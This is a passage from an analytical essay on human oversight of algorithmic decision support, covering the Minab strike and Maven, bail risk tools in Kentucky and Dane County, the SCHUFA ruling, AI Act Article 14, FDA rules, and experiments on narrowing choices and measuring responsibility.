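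Both explanations could be partly true, since commanders can accept weak evidence while reviewers also work too quickly. But they require different remedies. Reviewers with more time could still approve weak cases if the rules allowed it, and stricter rules would do little good unless reviewers applied them carefully. Records of how long reviewers spent, which evidence they opened and how often they rejected a target would help to show how far each explanation is true.

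### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school and its grounds in Minab, in southern Iran. The strike killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children, according to *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a newsletter article relaying a Bloomberg investigation. *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* (Hindustan Times, 2026) calls it the worst case of civilian harm from American operations in decades. A United Nations mission counted 157 deaths and found grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, according to *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026).

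Officials involved in an internal Pentagon review told Bloomberg that flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staff cuts and overreliance on AI had all contributed. The newsletter's headline therefore overstates AI's role. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target, according to EconoTimes. CNN reported that military personnel had ignored warnings about old entries in the database, according to Sgourdou (2026) in HuffPost's Greek edition.

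The Pentagon has not confirmed these accounts. It began an investigation in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) describes pressure from Congress in July to publish the findings. They were still unpublished on 26 November, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026).

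Maven's developer, Palantir, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly used Anthropic's AI model, Claude, at the time. The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike. David Petraeus, a retired American general, also believes a person made the final decision, according to EconoTimes.

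Human approval would not rule out any of the reported causes. If the database wrongly listed the school as a military site, an analyst could have checked Maven's recommendation against it and found that the two agreed. That check would not have caught the error if both relied on the same outdated record, and an analyst without AI might have made the same mistake. The evidence of overreliance on Maven would be stronger if newer images or warnings were available and people disregarded them because Maven had already proposed the target.

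The pace of the campaign could also have discouraged checking. Newsweek reports that Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, an average of at least one every 86 seconds. Many people would have worked on these targets at the same time, so the average does not measure how long anyone spent on the school.

US Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). A second automated check could catch this kind of error if it used newer images or an independent source, but relying on the same outdated record would only make the wrong target look better supported.

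## Bail recommendations and the law: when advice counts as the decision

The effect of automated advice is easier to study in bail decisions than in military targeting. Courts record thousands of similar decisions, and some courts have given judges a computer's advice in some cases but not in others, whereas outsiders can seldom find out what a commander would have decided without a targeting system. Soon after an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant can leave on a promise to return to court or must first deposit money, known as money bail or cash bail. Defendants who cannot pay may stay in jail.

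A pretrial risk tool adds up points for facts such as past convictions and missed court dates. The total predicts how likely the defendant is to miss court or be arrested again if released. To turn that prediction into a recommendation, somebody has to decide how much risk justifies requiring money bail.

### Kentucky: the same score with and without a recommendation

Kentucky has scored defendants since 1976, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides?* Under the version introduced in March 2011, 0 to 5 points meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 to 24 high. A court officer called a judge within a day of the defendant's arrival in jail and described the case. The judge decided in a few minutes. The officer could mention the risk level but did not have to.

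In June 2011, a new state law required judges to consider the risk level and recommended release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk. The scoring stayed the same. A judge could reject the recommendation by giving a reason as short as "flight risk". In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) used this change to separate the effect of the recommendation from that of the prediction.

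The legislators' recommendation departed from existing practice. About 90% of defendants qualified for it, but judges had been releasing only 32% without money bail. To match what judges were doing, the legislators would have had to set the cut-off at 4 points instead of 14. They could use the data to rank defendants by risk, but where to set the cut-off was a policy choice.

Albright compared about 131,000 cases from before and after the change. Among low-risk and moderate-risk defendants, release without money bail rose by 15 percentage points from 31%. There was no similar rise among high-risk defendants, who received no recommendation.

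A second comparison looks at defendants near the cut-off. After the change, those just below 14 points were 12.7 percentage points more likely to avoid money bail than those just above. Besides the different recommendations, the judge heard "moderate" for the lower scorers and "high" for the higher scorers, who more often had a felony conviction. But those other differences already existed before June 2011, when the gap was 6.5 percentage points. Subtracting that earlier gap leaves 6.2 percentage points attributable to the recommendation.

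That figure may still be slightly too high, because some judges probably ignored the risk levels until the law required judges to consider them. Albright estimates that judges had already used the levels in about 80% of cases, based on how decisions changed at the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the recommendation was the same on both sides. After adjusting for the remaining cases, the recommendation's estimated effect is between 4.6 and 6.2 percentage points. Since 16% of defendants just above the cut-off avoided money bail, this is an increase of 30% to 40%. The estimate relies on less than three months of data from before the change, which makes the earlier gap uncertain.

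### Who takes the blame

If a recommendation only conveyed the risk level, it should have had little effect on judges who already knew that level. Albright's explanation is that it lowered the personal cost of a lenient decision that went wrong. In a simplified version of the study's model, a judge demands money when

P(misconduct if released) × cost of the blame > P(jail if money is required) × cost of jailing

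Suppose a defendant has a 20% chance of misconduct if released and a 50% chance of staying in jail if the judge sets money bail. If the judge gives blame for misconduct a weight of 3 and jailing someone a weight of 1, the weighted risk is 0.6 (20% of 3) for release and 0.5 (50% of 1) for money bail, so the judge sets money bail. If a recommendation to release reduces the weight of blame to 2, the weighted risk of release falls to 0.4 and the judge releases the defendant, even though the judge's estimate of the chance of misconduct has not changed.

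Officials risk more blame for releasing a defendant than for jailing one, because people can see when a released defendant commits a crime but not when a jailed defendant would have behaved well. Albright mentions a Milwaukee prosecutor who faced calls for removal after a man released on low bail killed someone. Those calls came partly because the bail did not fit the man's risk assessment. In New York, judges have said in court that they released people only because the law forced them to.

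The Kentucky data fit this explanation, but they also fit others. Some judges may have followed recommendations to avoid the small burden of having to give a reason for rejecting them, or because they accepted that legislators were entitled to set the policy. Evidence from elections makes blame more plausible, because an approaching election makes a mistake worse for the judge without adding any information about the defendant. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* reports that, just before the vote, judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct rates hardly changed.

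A recommendation can therefore narrow or widen a judge's choice by changing the risk of blame. A recommendation to detain narrows it by making release riskier for the judge. Kentucky's recommendation to release may have widened it by protecting judges who already thought money bail unnecessary but did not want to be solely responsible for the result.

Changing bail decisions also does not necessarily reduce the number of people in jail. A brief from the American Constitution Society (2018) found that reforms in Kentucky and Virginia had little or no effect on incarceration rates, and that judges varied enormously in how closely they followed the tools. Some defendants whom judges released without money bail under the new law might otherwise have paid bail and gone home.

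### Dane County: advice that changed decisions without improving them

In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers ran a randomised trial of the Public Safety Assessment, a tool that dozens of American jurisdictions use. It scores a defendant's risk of missing court and risk of committing a new crime, each from 1 to 6, and flags a risk of violence. It uses age and criminal history, but not race or gender. A local formula combines the scores with considerations such as the county's resources and recommends either cash bail or a signature bond, which is release on a promise to return. Kosuke Imai's team explained in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) that the judge could accept, modify or ignore this advice. The order in which cases entered the system determined whether the judge saw the advice, so assignment was essentially random.

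A later analysis, *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025), covers 1,891 first arrests. The tool produced a recommendation for every case, including those in which the judge never saw it, so the researchers could count how often the judge would have agreed with it anyway.

The table compares these figures with those from a sister trial in Utah, where judges decided from written files without a hearing (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026, *Triage Score*). The percentages are calculated from the counts and shares that the two teams published.

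| How often the judge departed from the tool | Advice hidden | Advice shown |
|---|---|---|
| Dane County, all cases | 30.1% | 24.5% |
| Dane County, tool recommended cash bail | 56.7% | 48.4% |
| Dane County, tool recommended release | 14.9% | 11.4% |
| Utah, all cases | 57.7% | 51.7% |
| Utah, tool recommended release | 79.8% | 71.9% |
| Utah, tool did not recommend release | 14.7% | 15.6% |

Utah's judges rejected the tool's advice about twice as often as the judge in Dane County, but seeing the advice raised agreement with the tool by about 6 percentage points in both places. From the override rates alone, the tool would seem to have mattered much more in Dane County. In both trials, most of the agreement would have happened without any advice.

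Measuring whether the advice improved decisions is harder. If a judge requires cash bail, nobody learns how the defendant would have behaved on a signature bond. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. Random assignment offers a way round it. Let r be the unknown share of defendants who would be rearrested if given a signature bond. Cash bail is needless, by the trial's definition, for those who would not be rearrested, so

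needless cash bail = share given cash bail − (r − share given a bond and rearrested)

Since chance decided which cases came with advice, r should be about the same in both groups, and it cancels out when one group is subtracted from the other:

change in needless cash bail = change in share given cash bail + change in share given a bond and rearrested

Both terms on the right are observable. The first barely changed in Dane County, where the judge required cash bail in 25.2% of cases without the advice and 25.6% with it. Overall, Ben-Michael and colleagues found no statistically significant change in either kind of error, and their estimates were fairly precise.

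The judge had good reason not to follow the tool more closely. It recommended cash bail in more than a third of cases, and following it automatically would have led to more needless cash bail than the judge deciding alone. If needless cash bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as releasing someone who is then rearrested, the unaided judge did better than the tool. At lower ratios, the data did not clearly show which did better.

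These results use interim data from about 40% of the trial's cases, and the researchers present them as an illustration of their method. They also provide little evidence about how other judges would respond. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) uses the same data to simulate several judges and study how their biases would alter the measured effect. Real judges can differ widely. In one American bail system, 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. The other 10% did better on both accuracy and fairness, apparently because they used relevant information that the algorithm lacked.

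Whether the advice helped in Utah depends on values as well as accuracy. Judges who saw it required cash bail less often, so the advice looks more beneficial the more one counts cash bail itself as a harm. Imai and colleagues also criticise such tools for predicting how a defendant will behave if released, but not whether cash bail would change that behaviour. Some people would be rearrested with or without cash bail, and for others it could make a new crime more likely. A judge told only that a defendant is "high risk" may never consider whether bail would help.

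### SCHUFA: when a score counts as the decision

European law places some duties on automated decisions but not on advice, which gives companies a reason to describe their output as advice. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it affects them legally or in a similarly serious way. Exceptions apply when the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. Even then, the person must have safeguards, which for contracts and consent include the right to have a human intervene and to contest the decision.

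The leading case on when advice counts as the decision is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), from the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU). Lawyers usually call it SCHUFA, after the German company that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused a loan to a woman, identified as OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked the company for her data and for the deletion of entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in general terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It said that it only supplied information and that its business partners made the decisions.

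The German court that referred the case saw a gap in this arrangement. SCHUFA knew how it had calculated the score, but if, as it argued, it had made no decision, it did not owe OQ the explanation that the GDPR requires for automated decisions. The lender had made a decision but could not explain the score because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

The CJEU closed the gap by treating the score itself as an automated decision whenever a third party "draws strongly" on it to make, carry out or end a contract. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the court's reasoning that companies could otherwise get round Article 22, and that a low score led the bank to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". The court also read the article as a general prohibition, which applies even if nobody invokes it, according to Bristows' *Who is making the (automated)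 decisions?*

The judgment focuses on what the refusal depends on rather than who signs it. But the CJEU did not investigate lending practice. It relied on the German court's account of how strongly lenders use the score, as Verfassungsblog (2023) points out. In the bail trials, judges often agreed with advice they had never seen, so a close match between scores and refusals does not by itself show that the scores caused the refusals. A bank might have refused many of the same people after reading their accounts. Still, the match was reason enough for OQ to demand an explanation, because she had no other way to find out whether the score had decided her case.

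### Article 14 of the AI Act: the ability to disagree

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk systems include those that assess creditworthiness or eligibility for public benefits, and some that assist courts. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. The article also explicitly requires that they be able to remain aware of automation bias, especially when a system provides information or recommendations for human decisions. For certain uses of remote biometric identification, such as face matching, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

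Article 14 does not apply yet. High-risk systems on the Act's list of uses were due to comply from 2 August 2026, but amendments in 2026 moved the date to 2 December 2027. For AI in products covered by EU safety law, the date moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

Awareness is the weakest of these protections. In Skitka's flight experiments, teaching students about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors, and adding a second person reduced neither. The Act's separate checks may work better than two people sharing a screen, but only if the second person does not start from the first person's answer.

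The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, is sceptical of nominal human oversight. The EDPS's *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025) adopts four conditions from earlier research. Operators need a means to intervene, enough information to judge the output, real authority to overrule it, and intentions that fit the role. The paper argues that people may hesitate to overrule a system for fear of the consequences if it proves right. Where operators rely heavily on recommendations, it proposes a "presumption of automation by default", under which an organisation would treat the system as if it decided alone. The paper offers this as practical guidance, not an interpretation of the law.

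Its Polish example shows how an organisation can take away discretion that the rules allow. Between 2014 and 2019, an algorithm sorted unemployed people into three groups that received different levels of help. Job-centre advisers could change the result, but they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to do so. Some managers discouraged or banned changes because they feared scrutiny from above, and a better explanation of the score would not have helped an adviser under such a ban.

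In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which issued debt notices to welfare recipients from 2016 to 2019, staff had the authority and knowledge to stop wrong notices. But their targets rewarded the number of notices issued, and many staff processed them without a proper review.

### The FDA: one recommendation or several

Whether the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that advises clinicians depends on the software's design. Under a 2016 law, such software is not a medical device, and so avoids the FDA's device rules, if it meets four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or signals. It must work with ordinary medical information and give clinicians recommendations about prevention, diagnosis or treatment. It must also let them review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not have to rely primarily on the software.

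In its 2022 guidance, the FDA interpreted "recommendations" to exclude a single, specific answer, so software could qualify if it listed several suitable treatments but not if it named only one. The agency cited automation bias as a reason, arguing that people are more likely to over-rely on software when it offers a single answer or when they have to decide quickly.

The FDA relaxed this in a January 2026 revision. It now says it does not intend to enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, provided that only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Such software is still legally a device.

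Developers could satisfy the old rule by adding options that no sensible clinician would choose. The new rule removes the reason for this padding, but it depends on someone knowing in advance when only one option is appropriate. The computer in the storm experiment also chose a single route as the best, and that route was dangerous. If software wrongly treats a case as having one answer, it offers no alternatives when the clinician most needs to see them.

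### A clerk who almost never overrules the score

Suppose a company scores applicants for a European city's hardship loans and, in one year, rates 1,000 of them as too risky. A clerk may approve them anyway, but does so for only 10. This 1% override rate doesn't by itself prove that the clerk has no real choice, though it may seem to.

A clerk who refused 990 of 1,000 files after seeing the scores might have refused nearly all of them anyway, so the refusals alone don't show how much the score mattered. The city could test this by giving the same files to an equally experienced clerk with the scores hidden. Assuming the two clerks would otherwise have decided alike, the score might have changed as few as 5 outcomes if the second clerk refused 985 files, but at least 390 if the second clerk refused only 600.

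Deferring to the score could be sensible even if it changes 390 outcomes, provided the score predicts repayment better than clerks do. The city cannot easily check this because of the selective labels problem: people who are refused a loan never get the chance to repay it. It could test whether clerks read the files by including some with a deliberately wrong score, such as one calculated from another person's debts, and correcting the result before it affects anyone. Clerks who read the files should catch most of these errors, while those who approve scores unread will catch almost none, even though both might override 1% of scores in ordinary work. High override rates for drug alerts are similarly ambiguous.

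The city should also look at what happens after an override. If clerks must write a page to justify it and answer personally for every unpaid loan, but never for a needless refusal, they may read every file carefully and still refuse people who deserve a loan. Planted errors might not reveal this, because an obvious mistake gives clerks a safe reason to disagree.

An investigator would look for different evidence under each of the three sets of rules. The FDA's rules cover only medical software, so their row shows what the same approach would mean for bail recommendations.

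| Rule | Evidence to look for | Probable result for the city |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22, after SCHUFA | How often a low score leads to refusal, and whether the files contain other reasons | The score probably counts as an automated decision, since refusal follows in 99% of cases |
| AI Act Article 14 | Whether the clerk can understand, question and reverse the score, and whether the system's design helps the clerk notice over-reliance | The 1% rate justifies an inspection but does not prove a breach |
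| The FDA's approach | Whether the clerk can review the basis for the score, and whether the software offers one answer or several | A single score with secret weights would fail, however often the clerk overruled it |

The results differ because the rules protect different things. SCHUFA gives the applicant a claim to an explanation, so it makes sense to act on a strong pattern without proving its cause. Article 14 is meant to make disagreement possible, so the clerk's working conditions matter more than the number of overrides. The FDA can apply its approach before anyone uses the software, but an inspector who looked only at the design would miss a manager who punishes disagreement.

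If regulators judged the city only by its override rate, the city could satisfy them by telling clerks to overrule 5% of scores. Clerks could meet that quota by picking files at random, which would make the rate five times as high without anyone reading the files more carefully.

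## Limiting the options on purpose: the wildfire experiment

Article 14 of the AI Act aims to preserve people's ability to disagree with a system. Researchers at the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems in Germany removed part of that ability, and people made better decisions as a result. Their strongest evidence comes from a firefighting game in *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025).

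The experiment had 1,600 participants, recruited online, who each played ten games. The player sees a map of a forest divided into 100 squares, some of them on fire. Each turn, the player puts out one burning square, and the fire may then spread to healthy squares beside those still burning. It spreads more easily to squares with more trees. If the player leaves a burning square alone, it burns out after three turns. The score is the number of healthy squares left at the end.

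In most of the games, an AI faded some of the burning squares, and players could not choose them. This is level 3 on the ten-level scale of automation, where the computer narrows the options to a few. But the faded squares stayed on the map, so players could see what the AI had ruled out.

Players using the system at its best setting did 29.65% better than players without it and 2.31% better than the AI playing alone. The researchers measured performance by how many squares caught fire, counting later losses very slightly less. So for every 100 squares that players lost on their own, players with the system lost about 70 and the AI alone lost about 72.

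Letting the AI play by itself would therefore have achieved almost all of the improvement. Including a person added a small but statistically significant gain (p = 0.01). This gain may be slightly overstated, because the researchers chose the best setting using the same games they used to measure its advantage. However, several other settings also beat the AI.

### How the system decides which moves to remove

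The AI is a neural network trained on 150,000 simulated games to estimate how well a game will go after each possible move. Each turn, the system rescales these estimates so that the best move scores 1 and the worst scores 0. The player may choose any move whose score is within a set distance, called epsilon (ε), of the best:

best score − score of the move ≤ ε

Suppose that five squares are burning, and that putting them out scores 1.0, 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.

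| Epsilon | Scores of the moves the player may choose | Number of moves |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 1.0, 0.9 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 1.0, 0.9, 0.6 | 3 |
| 1 | 1.0, 0.9, 0.6, 0.3, 0 | 5 |

When epsilon is 0, the player can only carry out the AI's choice, much as pilots must fly the one manoeuvre that TCAS commands. When it is 1, the player can choose any option. These extremes amount to the AI deciding alone and the person deciding alone, so the best value should do at least as well on average as either, provided that the designers find it and conditions stay the same. In the experiment, players did best with values between 0.08 and 0.12. In the example, a value of 0.1 would leave two moves.

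The rescaling can exaggerate small differences. If only two squares are burning, one always scores 1 and the other 0, even if the AI's original scores for them were almost equal. A player with an epsilon of 0.1 then has no choice. Straitouri and colleagues used the same epsilon in every situation, but suggest that varying it might improve the results.

### Finding the best epsilon

The full rule also adds a small random amount to every score except the best. Without these random amounts, the player's options would change in sudden jumps. In the example, the move that scores 0.6 would never be available at an epsilon of 0.39 and always at 0.40. With random amounts of the size used in the experiment, it is available about 5% of the time at 0.38, 32% at 0.39 and always at 0.40.

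Because the options now change gradually with epsilon, so do the players' average results. Mathematically, there is a fixed number L such that, for any two values of epsilon,

difference in average result ≤ L × difference in epsilon

A result for one value is therefore informative about nearby values, and designers do not have to test them all.

The search for the best value begins by dividing the range from 0 to 1 in half. People play a few games at the midpoint of each half, 0.25 and 0.75. If one half does much worse than the other, the search drops it. It then divides what remains into smaller intervals, tests their midpoints with more games, and again drops those that fall too far behind. The permitted gap shrinks with the intervals, so the first rough tests eliminate only intervals that are clearly worse. When the allotted games run out, the search returns the midpoint with the best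 average.

The researchers tested this method on results they had already collected. For the same number of games, it came closer to the best epsilon than a method that spread the games evenly over 100 values. But the run they show used 30,000 results, almost twice as many as the 16,000 games people had played, so it must have used some of them more than once. A hospital could not experiment so freely, because each result would come from a patient. Simulation can reduce the number of real trials needed. Before the main experiment, the researchers used simulated players, modelled on 30 volunteers, to find the range of values most worth testing.

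### Why fewer moves can help

A person and an AI can do better together than either alone if they make different mistakes. The AI removes moves it scores as poor, including some the person would have chosen. The person then chooses among the moves the AI scores close to its top choice, where a little extra knowledge is most likely to matter. For example, a doctor may have learned something from talking to the patient that isn't in the record the AI receives.

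In the game, however, the AI had the same information as the player, so extra knowledge cannot explain why players using the system did better than the AI alone. More likely, the AI's scores were imperfect estimates, and players could sometimes pick a better move from those with similar scores. People who know more than the AI might improve on it by more, but the AI would also be more likely to remove the right move, because it would lack the information that made that move right.

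The system also spares people from deciding when to trust the AI. Clinicians using AI Consult could reject its red alerts, and the alerts they rejected were mostly good advice. The firefighting players could not override the AI in this way, because they could not choose the moves it had removed. But the experiment had no group that saw the same faded squares and could still choose them, so it does not show whether a hint would have been enough.

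### Strict and optional sets of answers

An earlier experiment did make that comparison, with a simpler task. In *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) asked 2,751 people recruited online to identify what was in blurred and distorted pictures, using 16 possible labels such as "dog", "boat" and "oven". People working alone were right 76.0% of the time, and an image-recognition model was right 84.8% of the time.

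The model supplied a prediction set, a short list of labels that might be right, instead of a single best guess. A method called conformal prediction determined the length of each list. The researchers first ran the model on 120 pictures with known answers and recorded the score it gave each right label. From these scores, they could find a cut-off that the right label would reach in, say, 95% of pictures. The set for a new picture contains every label that reaches the cut-off. If the cut-off is 0.25 and the model gives "dog" 0.6, "cat" 0.3 and "bear" 0.08, the person sees "dog" and "cat". For a clearer picture, the set might contain only "dog".

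Under the strict version of the system, people had to choose a label from the set, so

accuracy = share of sets containing the right label × share of those in which the person picks it

A smaller set makes the right label easier to pick but more likely to be missing. If 95% of the sets contain the right label and people pick it from 90% of those, they are right 85.5% of the time. The rule for the wildfire game involves the same trade-off, with epsilon in place of the cut-off.

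In the optional version, people could also select "Other" and then choose any label, so someone who recognised the object could still answer correctly when the set left out the right label. Even so, people were more accurate with the strict version at every cut-off that gave competitive results.

The researchers explain this by comparing two counts from the optional version. People gave a wrong answer when the set contained the right label more often than they found the right label outside the set. This comparison exaggerates the harm from the "Other" option, because some of those wrong answers may have been labels inside the set, and people using the strict version could have chosen those too. The difference in accuracy between the two versions is better evidence.

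The benefit of showing several answers also depends on how many are shown. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial that compared conformal sets, which grow when the model is less certain, with sets of a fixed size. People were more accurate with the conformal sets, although both kinds had the same guaranteed chance of containing the right answer.

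### When the right option is missing

The most serious objection to a strict system is that it makes some errors unavoidable. If the flight-planning computer had allowed pilots to fly only the first route it suggested, every pilot in the third case would have had to fly between the two storms.

The Max Planck group studied this problem as counterfactual harm, which occurs when a person who would have been right alone is wrong because of the system. Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024), in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, show how to estimate it before anyone uses the system. They assume that removing wrong labels never turns a person's right answer into a wrong one, so harm occurs only when

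the person is right alone, and the system removes the right label

Suppose someone identifies 76 of 100 pictures correctly without help. The system would remove the right label from the options for 4 of those 76, but would help the person get 14 of the other 24 right. Accuracy would rise from 76% to 86%, but the system would also cause four errors, which in medicine could harm four patients who would otherwise have been diagnosed correctly.

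The group found that every setting that restricted people's answers caused some counterfactual harm. There was also a trade-off, because the most accurate settings caused more harm than a limit of 1% would allow. Designers can keep expected harm below a limit by collecting people's unaided answers to a set of test cases and requiring that

(test cases harmed + 1) / (test cases + 1) ≤ limit

With 999 test cases and a limit of 1%, the system may remove the correct label in at most 9 of the cases that people got right without help.

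This reply is only partly satisfactory. Nobody can confirm the assumption behind it, because that would require the same person to answer the same question in both conditions with everything else unchanged. Experiments can test a weaker assumption, but it gives only a range for the harm, often a wide one. The method also treats all errors as equally bad, and the group tested it on only one set of pictures.

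An average can also hide who is harmed. In *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) warn that researchers occasionally misread the guarantee behind a prediction set. Sets that contain the right diagnosis for 95% of patients overall may do so much less often for some kinds of patients. The guarantee does not apply to the individual patient being examined, and the set does not show how plausible each diagnosis is.

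### Values, skill and responsibility

Every square in the game is also worth the same, and the researchers trained the AI to pursue the players' own goal of saving as many squares as possible. In a real fire, a commander might sacrifice a large area of forest to protect a village, or refuse to send a crew into danger. If the AI's scores leave out such considerations, it will remove moves the commander has good reason to choose.

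Hullman and colleagues also caution against judging decisions by accuracy alone. A doctor examining a skin condition may think psoriasis more likely than melanoma, a dangerous cancer, but still be right to test for melanoma because missing it would be much worse. Designers could build such differences in severity into the scores, but they would first have to decide how much each outcome matters. That is a policy question, as it was when Kentucky's legislators set the cut-off for release without money bail.

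People might also lose skill. Choosing between good moves keeps a player more involved than watching an AI play, but it gives no practice in recognising the bad moves that the AI removes. The player would need that skill if the AI failed. The wildfire experiment can't show how serious this problem is, because each session lasted 20 minutes at most.

Responsibility becomes less clear too. A person who makes the final choice may take the blame for a bad result, even if the system had removed every better option. The designers who set epsilon should arguably share that blame, but dividing it fairly requires knowing how much influence the person had.

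### Measuring how much choice remains

Nir Douer and Joachim Meyer proposed a measure of that influence. In *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, Douer and Meyer (2018) define a person's causal responsibility as the share of the uncertainty about the action that is left once the system's output is known:

responsibility = H(action | output) / H(action)

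H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. It is the sum of each possible action's probability times the base-2 logarithm of that probability, with the sign reversed. Entropy is 0 when the action is certain and 1 bit when there are two equally likely actions. Responsibility is 0 when the output fully determines the person's action and 1 when the output makes no difference.

Suppose that an alert sounds in half of all cases, and that the system is right 95% of the time both when it sounds and when it is silent. An operator goes against the system in 5% of cases, again equally often after an alert and after silence. Overall, the operator acts half the time, so H(action) is 1 bit. Once the output is known, there is a 95% chance that the operator will follow it and a 5% chance that the operator won't, so the remaining uncertainty is

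−(0.95 × log₂ 0.95 + 0.05 × log₂ 0.05) ≈ 0.29 bits

The operator's responsibility is therefore 0.29 / 1, or 29%. This figure is the same whether the operator overrides the system only when it is wrong or does so at random.

| What the operator does | Responsibility | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Always follows the system | 0% | 95% |
| Overrides it in exactly the 5% of cases where it is wrong | 29% | 100% |
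| Overrides it in a random 5% of cases | 29% | 90.5% |
| Ignores it and tosses a coin | 100% | 50% |

The coin-tosser has the most responsibility despite making the worst decisions, because the measure shows how far a person's actions vary independently of the system, not whether that variation reflects judgement or noise. Low responsibility is not necessarily a fault. Douer and Meyer calculate that if a system is more than twice as good as a person at telling real targets from false ones, a rational person's responsibility falls below 20%, even with full authority to overrule the system. They conclude that requiring a human in the loop does not ensure that the human has much influence.

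High responsibility can also make real decisions worse. In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, Douer and Meyer (2019) describe an experiment in which 60 students acted as factory inspectors. They judged whether an item was defective from the length of a rectangle, while a red or green light showed an automated system's classification. For half of the students, good and defective items looked so similar that someone relying on length alone would be right about 69% of the time. One of the two systems they used was right 87% of the time.

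To make the best use of both sources, these students should have had a responsibility of 12% with that system. Their measured responsibility was 46%, because they gave too much weight to their own poor view of the items. The system alone scored 2.3 on a scale of ability to tell good items from defective ones, but the students using it scored 2.0, so they would have done better to ignore the rectangles and follow the light.

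Any test of whether a choice is real therefore needs to measure results as well as influence. In the wildfire game, a player who picked at random from the permitted squares could have considerable responsibility without contributing any judgement. Researchers could check for this by comparing players' results with those of random picks from the same squares. The players did slightly better than the AI, which suggests that they contributed some judgement, since random picks would often replace the AI's first choice with a move it rated lower.

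## Designs that keep the choice real

To add judgement to a decision, and not just random variation, an operator needs at least two real options, evidence they can check independently, time to check it, authority to refuse the advice, and no automatic penalty for refusing.

A real choice requires comparing at least two live options, meaning options the operator has thought of, takes seriously and could carry out in time. Waiting, asking for help and admitting uncertainty are also options, and advice can make people less likely to choose them. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) describes experiments in which people could decline to answer questions. They declined less often when they could consult an AI, even when its advice was wrong and they had an incentive to be accurate.

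To correct bad advice, the operator also needs evidence from another source. Bayes' rule shows why, if we write it with odds:

odds after a check = odds before it × (chance of this result if the danger is real / chance of this result if it is not)

In the first section's example, 99 of 5,094 alerts were true, or odds of about 1 to 50. A further result that is ten times as likely when the danger is real as when it is not raises the odds to about 1 to 5, a probability of about 17%. A second display fed by the same faulty sensor would leave the odds unchanged. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, add that evidence must be accessible in practice, so that a person with the right expertise can recognise the conflict with reasonable effort.

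The time available for checking is the time left before the harm occurs, minus the time needed to act. Operators with no authority to refuse have little reason to use that time, because they couldn't act on any mistake they found.

Formal authority to overrule a system is not enough either, because people also consider what will happen to them if they use it. Jovchevski and colleagues mention NarxCare, an American system that scores patients' risk of misusing drugs. Doctors who depart from its recommendations may be labelled "overprescribers" and could lose their licences. Penalising people for refusing a recommendation, whatever their reasons, undermines their choice. An organisation can still review careless refusals and leave people a real choice, provided it gives careless agreement the same scrutiny.

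Some decisions, such as how to respond to a mid-air collision warning, should not meet these conditions.

### Asking for a judgement before showing advice

Cognitive forcing began with measures such as checklists and diagnostic "time-outs" in medicine and aviation. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied it to AI advice in an experiment with 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at a picture of a meal and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that contained less. A simulated AI suggested replacements, but on a quarter of the questions it failed to recognise the ingredient highest in carbohydrates.

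Some participants saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. Depending on the forcing design, others had to give an answer they could revise after seeing the advice, wait 30 seconds for the advice, or click a button to see it. The table shows how often people picked the right ingredient to remove.

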